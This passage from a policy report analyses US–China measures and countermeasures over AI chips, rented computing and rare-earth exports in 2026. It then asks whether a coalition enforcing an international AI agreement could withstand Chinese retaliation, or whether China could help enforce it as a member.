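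Auditors and inspectors have fewer ways to avoid retaliation because China can penalise them for the checks themselves. In August 2026 China banned all dealings with Altana Technologies, an American company whose software helps importers check their supply chains for forced labour. *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (Global Times, 2026) reports that officials accused Altana and five other organisations of assisting American sanctions. On 30 November three American departments and agencies warned that companies could face penalties under Decree 834 for checking or auditing a Chinese supplier (Stan, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*, 2026).

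China's commerce ministry rejected the warning the next day. According to Global Times' *China rejects US business risk warning* (2026), the ministry called the decrees a normal improvement of China's legal system and said that American restrictions were the real source of risk for companies. Both governments have an interest in blaming the other. Whichever is right, a company that has to satisfy the agreement's members that no chips reached a forbidden developer cannot trace a customer's owners without asking questions in China.

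### Protest and action over AI in 2026

Chinese officials condemned each of the year's main American measures against Chinese AI, but concrete countermeasures were rarer:

| American measure | Official response | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| June: the Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies | Beijing does not formally call its next steps retaliation | Restrictions on 56 American organisations two weeks later |
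| July: the Treasury threatens sanctions over distillation | Warning of "all necessary measures" | None announced in response to the threat |
| July: new limits on Chinese robots and more forced-labour listings | Measures described as a response | Drone export controls, blacklisting and a trade investigation on 5 August |
| October: the DeepSeek order becomes public | Protests from two ministries | None announced with the protests |
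| November: the rule on rented computing | Threat of countermeasures if Washington persists | None that China had tied to the rule by early December |

The June measures were fairly mild. China's finance ministry stopped government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies but exempted American-owned businesses established in China, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*. Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling Lists* infers from the timing and the targets that China was responding to the Pentagon, although Beijing had not formally said so.

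In July China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemony". China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that the ministry said many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models. The start-ups' objection may have been more useful to Beijing than a countermeasure, because an American government finds complaints from its own companies harder to dismiss.

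The countermeasures of 5 August were more substantial, but they were not a response to the threat against AI models. China Economic Net's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026) links them to actions by the Department of Homeland Security and the American communications regulator, which had just barred imports of new advanced robots.

China responded to the DeepSeek ban only with statements. The commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke it and promised to protect Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order covered 102 agencies, but ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) notes that there was no public sign that any of them had been using DeepSeek in their working systems. If DeepSeek lost almost no sales, China had little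 reason to risk a wider dispute.

The rule on rented computing was a much more serious blow. On 17 November, the day after the United States announced it, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

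Yet on 24 November China extended until 27 January 2027 its suspension of the general ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, while keeping the ban on sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). On 30 November it announced export controls on legged robots, but these could equally be a response to the American robot ban. China may also be waiting to retaliate. Existing data-centre customers do not need a licence until 17 February, more than a month after the pause on the rare-earth controls ends.

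### Can a great power force members to drop penalties?

The affiliates rule is good evidence that retaliation works. The United States suspended it within six weeks, for listed companies from every country, and has since extended the suspension. Tariffs and farm exports were part of the same deal, so the rare-earth controls were not the only reason for the suspension. But BIS had only just introduced the rule and had shown no doubts about it before China responded.

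The truce left in place the older US controls on advanced chips, which matter more for AI than the suspended affiliates rule. These controls include a rule that covers foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. That rule already required licences for most of the AI chip sales that the affiliates rule would have covered, so the United States gave up little control over AI chips by suspending the affiliates rule. A year later, three days before a summit, it extended its controls to rented computing, even though China still had the same power over magnet supplies. Retaliation seems to have protected Chinese subsidiaries that buy ordinary technology much better than it protected Chinese AI developers.

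China's retaliation may also have had effects that nobody outside government can see, because officials who remember the magnet shortage may never propose a rule that would provoke another. This could explain the decision not to put DeepSeek on the Entity List by June 2026, but there are several other possible explanations. Members of an AI coalition could be deterred in the same way, especially from imposing penalties they considered optional. Members that believed a training run threatened their survival should be much harder to deter, since a few closed car plants would seem minor by comparison.

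### Would a coalition hold out better?

A group of countries could withstand Chinese retaliation better than a single country could. If China cut off magnets to one member, the others could share some of theirs. If it cut off every member, Chinese magnet makers would lose most of their foreign customers, who would pay for factories elsewhere. Members could also split the cost of the stockpile, which none of them would need in full unless China retaliated against them all.

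China could use rules like Announcement 61 to try to stop members from helping each other. The announcement would require a licence for magnets made abroad with Chinese metal, which would let China forbid Japan to resupply Germany. To enforce this, China would have to punish Japan as well, which would widen the dispute and give Japan a stronger reason to side with the coalition. China might prefer to reward members that defect. It could give their factories general licences, like those it promised American users in 2025, while factories in other member countries waited.

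No coalition of the kind an AI agreement needs has faced Chinese retaliation. In 2025 the United States negotiated with China alone, and the Netherlands faced retaliation without any promise of help from the countries whose carmakers depended on Nexperia. A coalition would probably do better only if its members agreed in advance to share supplies, compensate any member that China targeted, and refuse separate deals. Otherwise each government would have good reason to seek its own exemption, and those that got one early would have less reason to support the rest.

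### If China were a member

China could use most of these powers to enforce the agreement if it were a member and the outside developer were in a small country. It could stop supplying the host country with magnets, battery materials and Chinese AI chips, and bar the developer from its cloud services and banks. Companies would no longer face conflicting orders from the two largest economies. The host country could retaliate in theory, as Antigua could against American copyrights, but it would have little that members needed.

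China would still have to enforce the rules on its own companies. Small Chinese refineries bought Iranian oil for years while the large state companies stayed away, and a small Chinese reseller could supply chips to a foreign laboratory in the same way. But Beijing had no agreement to enforce against the refineries, and it had good reason to want cheap oil. Having joined the AI agreement and given up its own largest training runs, China would have a strong interest in stopping a foreign laboratory from continuing such runs.
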